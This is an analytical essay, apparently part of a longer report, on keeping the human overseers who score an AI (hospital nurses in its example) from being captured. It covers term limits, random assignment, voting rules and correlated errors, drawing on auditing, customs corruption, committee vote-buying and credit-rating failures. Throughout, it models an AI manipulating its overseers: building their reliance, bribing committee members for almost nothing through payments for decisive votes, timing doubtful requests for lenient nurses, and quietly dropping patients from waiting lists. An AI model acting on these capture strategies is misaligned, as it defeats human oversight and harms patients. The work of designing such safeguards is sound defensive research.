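With g = 0.95, a = 1, c = 0.1 and h = 0.01, the first message brings the AI 0.097 in later approval over 15 rounds, less than the 0.1 the AI loses by sending it. Over 16 rounds, it brings 0.102. The break-even point is about 15.6 rounds, so the AI gains by building reliance in a 16-round relationship but never in a 15-round one. Later messages have less time to make up for what the AI loses by sending them and less reliance left to build, so if the first isn't worthwhile, none of them is.

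The limit gets shorter as the AI becomes more patient, but only up to a point:

| Discount factor | Longest term in which building reliance never benefits the AI |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | 25 rounds |
| 0.95 | 15 rounds |
| 0.99 | 11 rounds |
| 0.999 | 11 rounds |

Even an AI that valued next year's approval as much as today's would need more than ten later rounds to make up a loss of 0.1 at 0.01 a round. A hospital that knew the other values could therefore use 11 rounds without knowing how patient its AI was.

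In Oberman's model, the relationship ends with a reset that returns the person's reliance to a fixed starting level, as wiping a chatbot's memory might. Oberman doesn't extend the result to a change of nurse. Doing so assumes that each new nurse arrives with no reliance on the AI, which is unlikely if she has used it on another ward or at home. If she already follows its advice 40% of the time, the AI has that influence from her first day, however short her term.

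The extension also fails if the AI can build rapport quickly. Doubling h to 0.02 cuts the limit from 15 rounds to six. If h is 0.2, the AI recovers what it gave up to send a single message by the end of the next round, so even a two-round term is too long. An AI that deals with 50 nurses one after another also gets practice at winning them over, and may get faster.

The experiments on flattery and warmth suggest that building reliance may earn immediate approval. If it does, no term is short enough to remove the AI's incentive to build it, and rotation would only limit how much reliance builds up. At h = 0.01, a nurse who starts with no reliance can reach at most 0.13 by her fifteenth round.

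Oberman also shows that resets don't undo what the AI has already done. If it removed 30 patients from the waiting list during one nurse's term, they are still off the list when the next nurse arrives, and she may assume the shorter list is normal.

A round in this model is one exchange with the AI, so it may not make sense to set the limit in calendar time. Fifteen rounds take more than a year if the nurse sees one report a month, but only three weeks if she deals with the AI every working day.

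### Terms for auditors

Auditing has some of the most detailed rules on rotation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) limits how long an auditor may serve the same listed company, bank or insurer. It gives the "familiarity threat" as the reason, meaning the risk that auditors grow too close to a client to question it. Article 17, which Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces, sets separate limits for firms and for the partners who lead the work:

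| | Longest service | Time away before returning |
|---|---|---|
| Audit firm | 10 years, or up to 20 if the country allows it and the company invites public bids, or up to 24 if it allows it and two firms audit jointly | 4 years |
| Lead audit partner | 7 years | 3 years |

Countries may set shorter limits. The regulation also bars a company from replacing its auditor with another firm in the same European network, and a firm that merges with the company's auditor inherits the years already served.

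These limits are far longer than the reliance example would suggest. They also cap an auditor's service without guaranteeing it. A company must appoint its auditor for at least a year and may then renew, so an auditor in her second year can still hope for eight more years of fees if she keeps the client happy. Moore and colleagues proposed fixed terms, which would remove the pressure to please the client. A hospital could likewise appoint a nurse for one term that nobody can cut short or renew.

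The United States considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms and decided against it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US auditors, asked for comments on the idea in August 2011. Its chairman, James Doty, argued that term limits might relieve the pressure on auditors to protect long client relationships at investors' expense, according to the trade website Going Concern. Companies, their audit committees and accounting firms objected. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring rotation, though the bill still needed the Senate's approval (Journal of Accountancy, 2013). In February 2014 the board's chairman said it was no longer pursuing the project, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The existing rule stayed in place, which requires partners to rotate but not firms, according to Cooley's *PCAOB Nixes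 Mandatory Auditor Rotation*.

The head of the American accountants' professional body said there was no evidence that rotating firms would improve audits. His members stood to lose long-standing clients, so he was not a neutral judge. But the European regulation's justification for the limit also gives no estimate of how much it improves audits. The effect is hard to study because a company may keep an auditor for decades either because the auditor is lenient or because the accounts are sound. No experiment appears to have assigned long and short audit terms at random, so the support for rotation comes mainly from the bribery experiments and the argument about familiarity.

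### What a new issuer doesn't know

New issuers make mistakes that experienced ones avoid, such as turning down good requests because they don't know the AI's work. Abbink points out that rotation also costs money, because officials need more training and may want higher pay for mastering several jobs. His experiment didn't measure any of these costs.

Suppose a nurse needs three months to learn how to trace a missing patient through the hospital's records. That is a fifth of a 15-month term but three-quarters of a four-month term. She has the most reason to ask the AI for help while she is learning, so very short terms could replace an issuer who has grown dependent on the AI with a series of issuers who depend on it from the start.

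How one issuer briefs the next matters for the same reason. The European regulation requires an outgoing auditor to give the incoming one a file of relevant information. A captured nurse who writes such a file may pass on her excuses for the AI, and an AI that writes it can choose how to describe its own record. The hospital could have someone who has independently checked the records write the file, and have the new nurse trace a sample of patients herself before she reads it.

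Replacing people one at a time also preserves knowledge. The regulation requires audit firms to rotate their senior staff one by one rather than as a whole team. If three nurses score the AI and the hospital replaces one every five months, each serves for 15 months and a newcomer always has two colleagues who know the work. But those colleagues can also teach the newcomer to score the AI leniently.

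Reducing contact may be better than shortening terms. A nurse who receives one fixed-form report a month, and does the rest of her work without the AI, could serve for 15 months and have only 15 exchanges with it. That would give her time to learn the job while leaving the AI few chances to influence her.

### How brokers in Madagascar got the inspectors they wanted

Rotation also fails if somebody with a stake in the schedule can change it. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) found strong signs that this had happened at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port.

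About 16 inspectors a year worked there, checking declarations that customs brokers filed for importers. Under the official rules, a computer gave each declaration to an inspector at random, with faster inspectors getting more. An inspector who handled 6% of all declarations should therefore have handled about 6% of any one broker's. In the 2021 version of the study, Chalendard and colleagues looked for inspectors who handled a particular broker's declarations far more often than chance would explain. These inspector-broker pairs accounted for 10.3% of the declarations in the sample, which covered January 2015 to November 2017.

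These declarations tended to carry higher taxes and to undervalue the goods, yet inspectors cleared them faster and recorded fraud in them less often. The study estimates that they would have brought in 26% more tax without this special treatment. Brokers probably bribed computer staff or the port manager to send their declarations to cooperative inspectors. Nobody observed the bribes, but other explanations, such as heavy workloads or familiarity, did not account for the pattern.

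An inspector's time at the port was by far the best predictor of involvement, and newcomers were much less likely to take part. This fits the idea that corrupt relationships take time to form, though it doesn't prove that moving inspectors would have prevented them. The scheme sent the most valuable cargo to the inspectors who took part most. They therefore collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, and a manager who judged them by revenue would have rated them among the best.

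After seeing an early version of the findings, the customs service handed the draw to an outside company, GasyNet, in November 2017. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but they returned about four months later. Computer staff had apparently found a way to switch off the notice GasyNet received when a declaration arrived. Of 17,736 declarations, 1,275, or about 7%, never entered the draw, and these went disproportionately to inspectors who had met the same brokers unusually often before. The declarations that GasyNet did assign included hardly any suspicious pairings. The customs service also disciplined some inspectors around the time of the initial fall, so the change to the draw may not fully explain it.

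In Gujarat, the researchers themselves assigned the auditors, which left less room for this kind of interference. A hospital should keep its draw on a system that the AI can't reach, and have someone compare the reports the AI submitted with those that entered the draw. GasyNet found the missing declarations by making this kind of comparison daily.

When a nurse is absent, the hospital should draw her replacement by lot too. Toamasina's port manager could reassign declarations when inspectors failed to turn up, and he reassigned about 6% of them. He was more likely to do this when the computer had not picked one of the broker's usual inspectors.

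The study's detection method would also work for nurses. If each of 200 reports goes at random to one of ten nurses, each nurse should score about 20. A particular nurse has less than a one in a thousand chance of scoring 35 or more, so a total that high is a good reason to look at how she got them.

### Fixed terms, random draws and cooling-off periods

A fixed term gives the nurse time to learn and lets the hospital plan. But people still make deals when they know the relationship will end. Abbink's fixed pairs knew they would play 30 rounds, and their officials still made the harmful choice 43% of the time. A published schedule also helps an AI time its requests. If a lenient nurse replaces a strict one in July, the AI can hold back its most doubtful requests until then.

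Random draws prevent that, provided the hospital draws the nurse only after the AI has submitted its work. They also make it harder for the AI and a nurse to trade favours. If the hospital draws one of 12 nurses each month, the nurse the AI helps in March has only a one-in-12 chance of scoring it in April. But drawing from a small group doesn't keep relationships short. If the hospital draws one of four nurses each day, each will have had about 15 exchanges with the AI after 60 working days. The hospital should therefore count each nurse's exchanges with the AI as well as her months in the role.

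A cooling-off period keeps a former issuer away for a while. It can let her reliance fade before she returns. If 5% of it fades each month, half is gone after about 14 months, but at 1% a month that takes almost six years. The European limits on auditors' return serve this purpose. A cooling-off period can also be meant to stop the AI from rewarding her once she has left. For that, a hospital would have to stop the AI from doing personal favours for former issuers, much as Moore and colleagues would bar auditors from taking jobs with their clients.

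Cooling-off periods require more people, especially when terms are short. With 15-month terms and 14 months away, the hospital needs about two nurses for each post. With three-month terms and the same time away, it needs six, and all of them must know how to check the records without the AI.

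## Diverse issuers and how many must agree

Besides rotating which nurse makes each decision, a hospital can ask several nurses to make the same decision. Whether this makes capture harder depends on how many of them must agree. We assume for now that capturing one nurse doesn't make the AI more likely to capture another.

Suppose any one of 100 nurses can grant the AI its score, and each has a 2% chance of being someone the AI could capture. The chance that at least one is capturable is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Even with 35 nurses, the chance is above 50%. The AI still has to find a capturable nurse, but the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to pick out gameable users when they were only 2% of all users.

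Now suppose nine nurses vote, and the AI captures each with probability 0.1. If a majority must agree, the chance that the AI has captured enough of them is about 0.09%. Stricter rules reduce it further, but honest nurses make mistakes too. If each nurse wrongly refuses 5% of the scores the AI deserves, the rules compare as follows:

| Approvals needed, out of nine | Chance that the AI has captured enough nurses | Deserved scores refused |
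|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | Almost none |
| 3 | 5.3% | Almost none |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.003% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 0.8% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 37% |

Refusing 37% of deserved scores weakens the AI's reason to earn them. If a score is worth 10,000 to the AI and honest work requires giving up other things it values at 7,000, the AI does better not to do the work under unanimity, because the work earns it only 6,300 on average. Under majority rule, the same work earns it almost 10,000.

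The same rule has the opposite effect if the AI keeps its reward until the nurses vote to withdraw it, as in Redwood Research's proposal. If all nine must agree to withdraw the reward, the AI needs only one captured nurse to keep it, and it has a 61% chance of capturing at least one.

Differences between nurses also help or harm depending on how many must agree. If the AI has an independent 10% chance of capturing each of two nurses, it has a 19% chance of capturing at least one and a 1% chance of capturing both. Suppose the hospital replaces them with one nurse the AI can never capture and one it has a 20% chance of capturing. The average is still 10%, but the chance of capturing at least one rises to 20%, and the chance of capturing both falls to zero.

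Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, uses earlier work by the economists Sah and Stiglitz to show when two honest but fallible people should both have to approve something. Let g be the share of requests that are good, b the share of bad requests that each nurse grants, and r the share of good ones that each refuses. If a bad approval does harm H and a good one brings benefit G, requiring both nurses is better than accepting either one's approval when:

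(1 − g) × b(1 − b) × H > g × r(1 − r) × G

Suppose b = 0.1 and r = 0.05. If half of all requests are good, requiring both issuers to approve is better when the harm from a bad approval is at least 53% of the benefit from a good one. If 95% of requests are good, the harm has to be at least about ten times the benefit.

### How to win a committee for almost nothing

One might expect five nurses to cost about five times as much to bribe as one. But Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, shows that an outsider can sometimes win a committee's vote at no cost. Dal Bó (2004), in an earlier version of *Bribing Voters*, gives the example of a property developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours. The sale goes through if at least two vote for it. Say each neighbour would lose £10,000 from the sale. The developer promises each of them £1 for voting yes, plus £10,000 if that vote proves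 decisive, meaning that the sale would have failed without it. Each neighbour then faces these results:

| How the other two vote | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | £0 | Gains £1 |
| One yes, one no | £0 | Loses £10,000 on the sale, receives £10,001 |
| Both yes | Loses £10,000 | Loses £9,999 |

Each neighbour is £1 better off voting yes whatever the others do, so all three vote yes and no vote is decisive. The developer pays £3 for a sale that costs the neighbours £30,000. If one of them had owned the land alone, she would have wanted more than £10,000 to agree.

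Promising one another to vote no doesn't help the neighbours, because each still gains £1 by breaking the promise. The method works on a committee of any size under any rule short of unanimity. The developer needs to make offers to only one more person than the number of yes votes required, which means six people on a committee of nine that decides by majority. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so the developer would have to pay the three neighbours the full £30,000.

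The developer's offer gets around a voter's concern about the result, but not the personal consequences of her vote, such as guilt or a risk of punishment. Suppose each of three nurses would mind a bad approval as much as losing 10,000, and would also expect to lose 4,000 personally by voting for it. A nurse who decided alone would want at least 14,000. The AI can win all three votes for about 12,000 by paying each nurse 4,000 and promising another 10,000 only if her vote is decisive. When all three vote for approval, no single vote is decisive, so the AI never pays the larger sum. Penalties for individual votes therefore still deter committee members, whereas the nurses' concern for patients may have little effect.

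### Visible votes and believable promises

The AI can make this kind of offer only if it can see how each nurse voted. If it sees only the result, it has to promise a majority of the nurses money if the request passes, and then pay them. In Dal Bó's example, the developer's cost rises from almost nothing to just over £20,000. Even a published vote count carries some risk. Dal Bó reports that more complicated offers tied to the count can also win a vote cheaply, though less reliably.

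When votes are secret, nobody can hold individual voters responsible. Dal Bó thinks legislators should vote openly if their constituents are well informed and likely to remove those who vote badly. A hospital can hide votes from the AI and still hold nurses responsible by recording each nurse's vote but telling the AI only whether it received the score.

The nurses must also believe that their votes are secret. Guerra and Justesen (2022), in *Vote buying and redistribution*, note that vote buying remains common in developing countries with secret ballots. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, suggest that this is partly because a politician's offer to buy a vote can make the voter doubt that the ballot is secret. An AI's offer might have the same effect on a nurse, even if the AI cannot see her vote.

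The promise must also be believable, but the AI can make up for some doubt by promising more. If a nurse thinks there is only a 50% chance that the AI will pay for a decisive vote, perhaps because the hospital may replace it next month, the AI can promise 20,000 instead of 10,000. The larger promise costs the AI nothing extra if everyone accepts, but at some point she will stop believing that the AI has that much to give.

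A buyer can capture a committee cheaply without special payments for decisive votes. In Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, each of three committee members would lose a privately known amount between 0 and 1 if the proposal passed. The buyer pays a fixed bribe for each yes vote and wants to be certain of winning. Bribing two members takes 1 each, or 2 in total, while bribing all three takes slightly more than 8/27 each, or about 0.89 in total.

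A third bribe makes each vote less likely to be decisive. If the other two members vote yes whenever their loss is below v, a member's own vote is decisive with probability 2v(1 − v). If her own loss is also v, she expects to lose 2v²(1 − v) by voting yes. This is never more than 8/27, so the buyer can win all three votes for 8/9 in total, slightly less than the 1 needed to be certain of winning over a single person who decides alone. Capture is most expensive when the vote must be unanimous. Louis-Sidois and Musolff also find that doubling both the committee and the number of votes needed less than doubles the cost.

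Dal Bó considers letting members first vote secretly, after they hear the offers, on whether to require unanimity. If any one member could impose unanimity, the developer would have to pay all three neighbours in full. If all three had to agree to impose it, the developer could block the change by paying one of them about £10,000. A hospital could let any nurse secretly demand a unanimous vote on a particular request, for example because the AI had made her an offer. The hospital would then wrongly refuse 37% of the good requests that somebody had challenged, rather than 37% of all good requests. Dal Bó warns that members with different preferences could use this right to veto whatever they disliked.

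### The P + epsilon attack

Designers of blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers that no single party controls, have met a similar problem. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an attack that Andrew Miller devised against SchellingCoin, a scheme in which users vote on whether a statement is true. Those who vote with the majority receive a reward, P, and the others receive nothing. The scheme's designers hoped each user would vote honestly because they expected the other users to do so.

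A hospital would create the same incentive if it paid nurses for agreeing with one another. Suppose each nurse earns 10 when her verdict matches the majority's. The AI submits a bad request and promises 11 to any nurse who approves it and is outvoted. Each nurse then receives:

| | If she refuses | If she approves |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the others refuse | 10 | 11 |
| Most of the others approve | 0 | 10 |

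Approving pays more in both cases. If the nurses care only about money, they all approve, nobody is outvoted, and the AI pays nothing. Even if every nurse were sure the attack would fail, each would still earn more by joining it. A blockchain also lets the attacker make a believable promise, because a program on it can pay out automatically. An AI with access to money could use such a program too.

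One defence Buterin considers is to have voters put down deposits that they lose if they end up in the minority, so the attacker would have to promise more than the deposit. In a hospital, deposits would also punish an honest nurse who noticed something her colleagues had missed. Voters could also agree that just under half of them will vote falsely, so that the truth still wins and the attacker has to pay the bribes. But if the bribe is large enough, each voter does better by voting falsely every time, and the agreement collapses. A simpler remedy for the hospital is to pay nurses for agreeing with later checks of patients' records, as the researchers in Gujarat paid auditors for accuracy.

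Buterin points out that Bitcoin's method for agreeing on transactions has the same weakness but had survived, perhaps because enough people behave altruistically to make attackers doubt they would succeed. That is some reason not to take the zero price literally. Dal Bó's result is also theoretical, and real nurses might refuse an insulting offer or report it.

### Groups in bribery experiments

If the AI has a 10% chance of capturing each nurse independently, requiring two to agree should cut its chance of success to 1%. Laboratory experiments suggest the chance may be higher when the two decide together. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that requiring two people to make a decision jointly increased corrupt behaviour. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared groups with individuals in China and Germany,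 and found that groups were more corrupt both when offering bribes and when deciding whether to take them.

Schikora also found that arguments about making money tended to crowd out altruistic ones in the messages that partners exchanged. The hospital should therefore have nurses vote before they discuss a request. They would vote without hearing what the others know, but they could still discuss the request afterwards and record any change of mind.

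### Dividing the evidence between regulators

The hospital can also divide up the checking, so that no nurse controls all the evidence. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) argues that splitting tasks among several regulators protects against capture, even if each of them would take a bribe. Laffont works through a version with two regulators and one firm.

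In the hospital's case, suppose the AI gains 10,000 if nobody reports the patients it has dropped, and half of what it spends on a bribe reaches the nurse. It can offer her up to 5,000 to keep quiet, so the hospital must pay her at least that much for a report. Suppose she searches the records and phones patients, and each method has an independent 60% chance of finding the problem. At least one succeeds 84% of the time, so if the AI has dropped patients, the hospital pays 4,200 on average.

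Now suppose two nurses use one method each. The hospital pays 5,000 to a nurse who reports the problem alone and nothing if both report it. A nurse who finds it doesn't know whether her colleague has found it too. If her colleague has, the AI gains nothing from one nurse's silence and won't pay for it. If her colleague hasn't, a report earns her as much as the bribe would. Exactly one nurse finds the problem 48% of the time, so the hospital's average payment falls to 2,400.

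This saving is larger when the nurses' evidence overlaps more. If the two methods always found the same patients, neither nurse could sell her silence, and the hospital would not have to pay for reports. But the second nurse would find nothing that the first had missed. A hospital with enough staff could have two nurses use each method, so that the different methods catch more problems and the nurses who share a method keep one another honest.

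The saving disappears if the nurses collude, or find out what the other has seen before deciding whether to report it. Laffont warns that regulators who supervise one another can easily trade favours, so the hospital shouldn't have the two nurses check each other's work. Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of powers and development*, find that dividing powers is more valuable in developing countries and also costs more to implement there, for the same reasons. One, according to Laffont, is that collusion is harder to detect.

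When the United States split its maritime agency in two, investors took this as bad news for shipping companies, according to *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?* (Marín Uribe and Sicotte, 2003). This is limited evidence for the theory, because it is a single case and shows what investors expected rather than how the two agencies later behaved.

### Which differences between issuers matter

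If issuers work for different employers, no single manager can dismiss, reward or overrule them all. Arthur Andersen's leaders, by contrast, overruled the firm's internal standards group. But no experiment seems to have varied only the issuers' employer, and the Gujarat experiment changed several of the auditors' ties at once.

Differences in income can make capture cheaper. Suppose the smallest bribes that nine nurses would accept are 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 9,000. An AI that knows this can bribe the cheapest nurse for 1,000 or the cheapest five for 15,000. If every nurse wanted the average of 5,000, bribing one would cost 5,000 and bribing five would cost 25,000. Bribing all nine costs 45,000 in both cases. Ortner and Chassang's proposal to vary what supervisors have to lose therefore depends on hiding the differences from the AI, and support for the proposal is theoretical.

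Expertise probably matters when issuers would otherwise share a blind spot. A checker with different habits might have caught the programs that fooled the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments don't settle whether experts are harder to persuade.

The evidence on culture is even weaker. Bühren's rotation experiment found similar behaviour in China and Germany, and the weak preference for agreeable answers in the five-country Community Alignment data may have little to do with nationality.

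The case for mixing issuers with different exposure to the AI is stronger, because someone who has never used it can't have formed the kind of attachment that Kirk and colleagues observed. In the earlier example, the nurses who worked with the AI granted more requests, both good and bad, than those who had no contact with it. If the two groups' mistakes are unrelated, requiring one nurse from each group to agree would let through only 1.5% of bad requests but refuse 23% of good ones. Accepting either nurse's approval would refuse fewer than 1% of good requests but let through about a third of bad ones. The hospital could require both approvals and send any disagreement to a third nurse, who checks the patient's records herself.

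## How correlated issuers fail together

The odds for a panel of nine nurses depend on the assumption that capturing one nurse doesn't make the AI more likely to capture another. That is hard to believe when the same AI talks to all nine, the same hospital pays them and they took the same training course. Issuers are correlated when their capture has shared causes, so that if the AI has captured one, it is more likely to have captured the others.

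Suppose each of the nine nurses still has a 10% chance of being captured, but there is now a 5% chance that some shared cause, such as a new service they all come to rely on, lets the AI capture all nine at once. If that doesn't happen, the AI has about a 5.3% chance of capturing each nurse independently. Each nurse's overall risk is still 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053, or about 10%, so a manager who assessed the nurses one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that the AI has captured a majority rises from about 0.09% to about 5%.

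| Approvals needed, out of nine | Chance of enough captured nurses if captures are independent | Chance with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 42% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 5.0% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 5.0% |

With the shared cause, requiring all nine nurses to agree protects the hospital no better than a simple majority, and it still means refusing 37% of deserved scores. In this example, correlation helps the hospital only where one or two captured nurses are enough for the AI. For instance, the AI needs only one if all nine must agree before it loses a reward. Correlation helps in these cases because captures tend to fall on the same panels, which leaves more panels with no captured nurse.

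### The effective number of issuers

Statisticians describe this loss by asking how many independent issuers a correlated group is worth. The average of n independent judgements varies less than a single judgement, and its variance is 1/n as large. If every pair of judgements has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n as large. A group of n correlated issuers is therefore as reliable as this many independent ones:

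n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the example, the AI has captured both nurses in any given pair 5.26% of the time, compared with 1% if captures were independent. The correlation r is (0.0526 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.47, so the nine nurses are worth about 1.9 independent ones. Adding more nurses would bring that number closer to its limit of 1/r, or about 2.1, but never above it. Clemen and Winkler (1985) concluded in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that any set of dependent information sources is likewise equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

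*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence related to another in 1,000 pairs, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

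People seem to be less correlated. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions. But Kohli treats the judges as interchangeable, and nobody was trying to win them over.

The formula describes the reliability of an average, and it can badly understate the chance that all the nurses fail together. Suppose the shared cause has a 1% chance of occurring, and each nurse's overall risk is still 10%. The correlation falls to 0.09, which makes the nine nurses equivalent to about 5.2 independent ones under the formula. Yet the AI captures all nine 1% of the time, while it would capture all of five independent nurses only once in 100,000 times.

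### An argument that works on most people

The AI talks to all the nurses, so whatever it learns from persuading one can help it persuade the next. The nurses can therefore fail together even if they never talk to one another and no shared cause reaches all of them.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI finds an argument that captures 55% of nurses, and that otherwise it captures only 5% of them. Each nurse's risk is again 10%. The correlation is 0.25, which makes the nine nurses equivalent to three independent ones. The chance of a captured majority is 6.2%, higher than in the first example, even though the nurses there were equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones. With 101 nurses, the chance rises to about 8.4%, because an argument that works on slightly more than half of people will probably capture a majority of a large panel, while a small panel is more likely to resist it by luck.

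Political theorists study a related question, which is when a group judges better than its members. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) holds that if voters are each more likely than not to be right and vote independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1992) extended the theorem to correlated votes and showed that a majority can still do better than a typical member if the average correlation is low enough. Kaniovski (2008) found that adding members to a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less accurate, up to a certain size. But Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) conclude that large crowds, though fallible, do better than small groups.

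That conclusion depends on assumptions about how often a question misleads most voters. These may be reasonable for an ordinary jury, which takes the cases that come to it. But an AI can search for the requests and arguments that mislead most nurses, so the hospital shouldn't assume such cases will be rare.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

People can also fail together when no one is trying to mislead them. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

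Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs to decide, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from one specification and had instructions not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and on two of those tests eight failed together.

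About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which fails in close cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people get the same parts wrong. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested.

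*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) lists common training, a shared programming language and shared reference books as explanations for common faults. But all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had found at that point involved programs from both universities, so training at the same university may not explain them. Bringing in nurses from another hospital may therefore do little about a mistake that most nurses would make.

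The experiment also gives some reason to keep a panel. By the published counts, a single program was wrong about 700 times in a million tests on average. A majority of three programs picked at random would have been wrong about 37 times, and a majority of three independent programs about once. Voting among the correlated programs would have removed most of the errors, though far fewer than the engineers expected. A hospital can hope for a similar gain against its nurses' ordinary mistakes. It can expect less against an AI that chooses what to submit, since the AI could look for cases where the nurses fail together.

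### Raters who use the same tools

Issuers who consult the same software can share its errors without meeting. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke data and a program trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing, the researchers estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the 46 summaries. The study was small, and the task suits chatbots unusually well.

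A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), found a similar rate of language model use on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. The summaries that seemed to come from a language model were also more alike, scoring 45.6% for similarity, compared with 27.1% for the rest.

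Newer measurements differ widely between sites. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, and suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% of those on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers to those workers' 712,930 submissions, rather than guessing from the text. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those. The 1% figure may be too low, since most of the workers also used other chatbots and the researchers didn't have those records.

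A panel has a problem when most of its members consult the same chatbot about the same item. Suppose nine raters decide independently whether to consult it. If each does so 1% of the time, a majority almost never does so on the same item. If each does so a third of the time, a majority does on about 14% of items, and if each does so 80% of the time, this rises to about 98%. The evidence from Prolific suggests that careful recruitment can keep this problem small. But about half of the submissions ChatGPT had helped with involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended text. Researchers also approved 99.6% of the submissions ChatGPT had helped with, including all 60 on which they had made a payment decision and whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

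Asking each rater to use a different chatbot would help less than one might expect. In Kohli's test, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each contained models from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 AI judges was worth about 2.6 independent votes, though it still outperformed each of its members. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, and that changing the model family or the instructions did not eliminate their shared errors.

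### The credit rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors rely on their grades. In the terms used here, the agencies were the issuers, the investors were the principal and the reward was the top grade, AAA. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 US Senate subcommittee report, notes that by some accounts Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue about 98% of all ratings.

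Moody's and S&P gave AAA grades to securities built from home loans, then, starting in July 2007, cut the vast majority of those grades to junk. A US Senate subcommittee blamed the agencies' pursuit of market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and too few staff. The banks that created the securities also paid for the ratings, so the agencies depended on them for new business, according to *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* (Panchuk, 2011), an article in the trade outlet HousingWire.

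The rating agencies all made the same error about correlation. Many of the securities were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many debts and pay some investors before others. The investors who are paid first lose money only if many of the debts fail together. When house prices fell across the country, far more of the debts failed together than the ratings had allowed for.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA portions of CDOs defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had. Investors had paid extra for the second rating, which should have made a CDO safer to buy. An earlier version of the study found that the two agencies' assumptions about how debts fail together differed considerably, so identical models didn't cause the failure. But when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, an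 agency tended to raise its own rating above what its model supported. A hospital that hired two firms to score its AI could likewise get two inflated scores if both firms wanted the AI developer's business.

Other evidence supports multiple ratings. Morkoetter, Stebler and Westerfeld (2015), in *Do Multiple Credit Ratings Pay Off?*, studied about 154,600 slices of American mortgage securities and found that when a slice had several ratings, agencies put more effort into revising them and were better at telling risky slices from safe ones. This and the less favorable evidence could both be right, because an agency can rank securities correctly by risk while grading them all too high.

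We can't tell from this case how much of the failure was due to capture. HousingWire reported that S&P said it, like many others, had not foreseen the speed and extent of the housing downturn. If that is true, paying the agencies differently would not have been enough. In *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, told the Senate that all three agencies had failed to assess the new mortgage products adequately. The first cause he listed was a lack of oversight by the securities regulator.

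### Measuring shared errors

The hospital can estimate how correlated its nurses' errors are by giving all of them the same planted requests, each of which they should refuse. Suppose two nurses each wrongly approve 20 out of 200. If their errors were independent, they would have about two in common. If they have 11 in common, the correlation is (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.5. Nine nurses with that correlation are equivalent to only 1.8 independent nurses.

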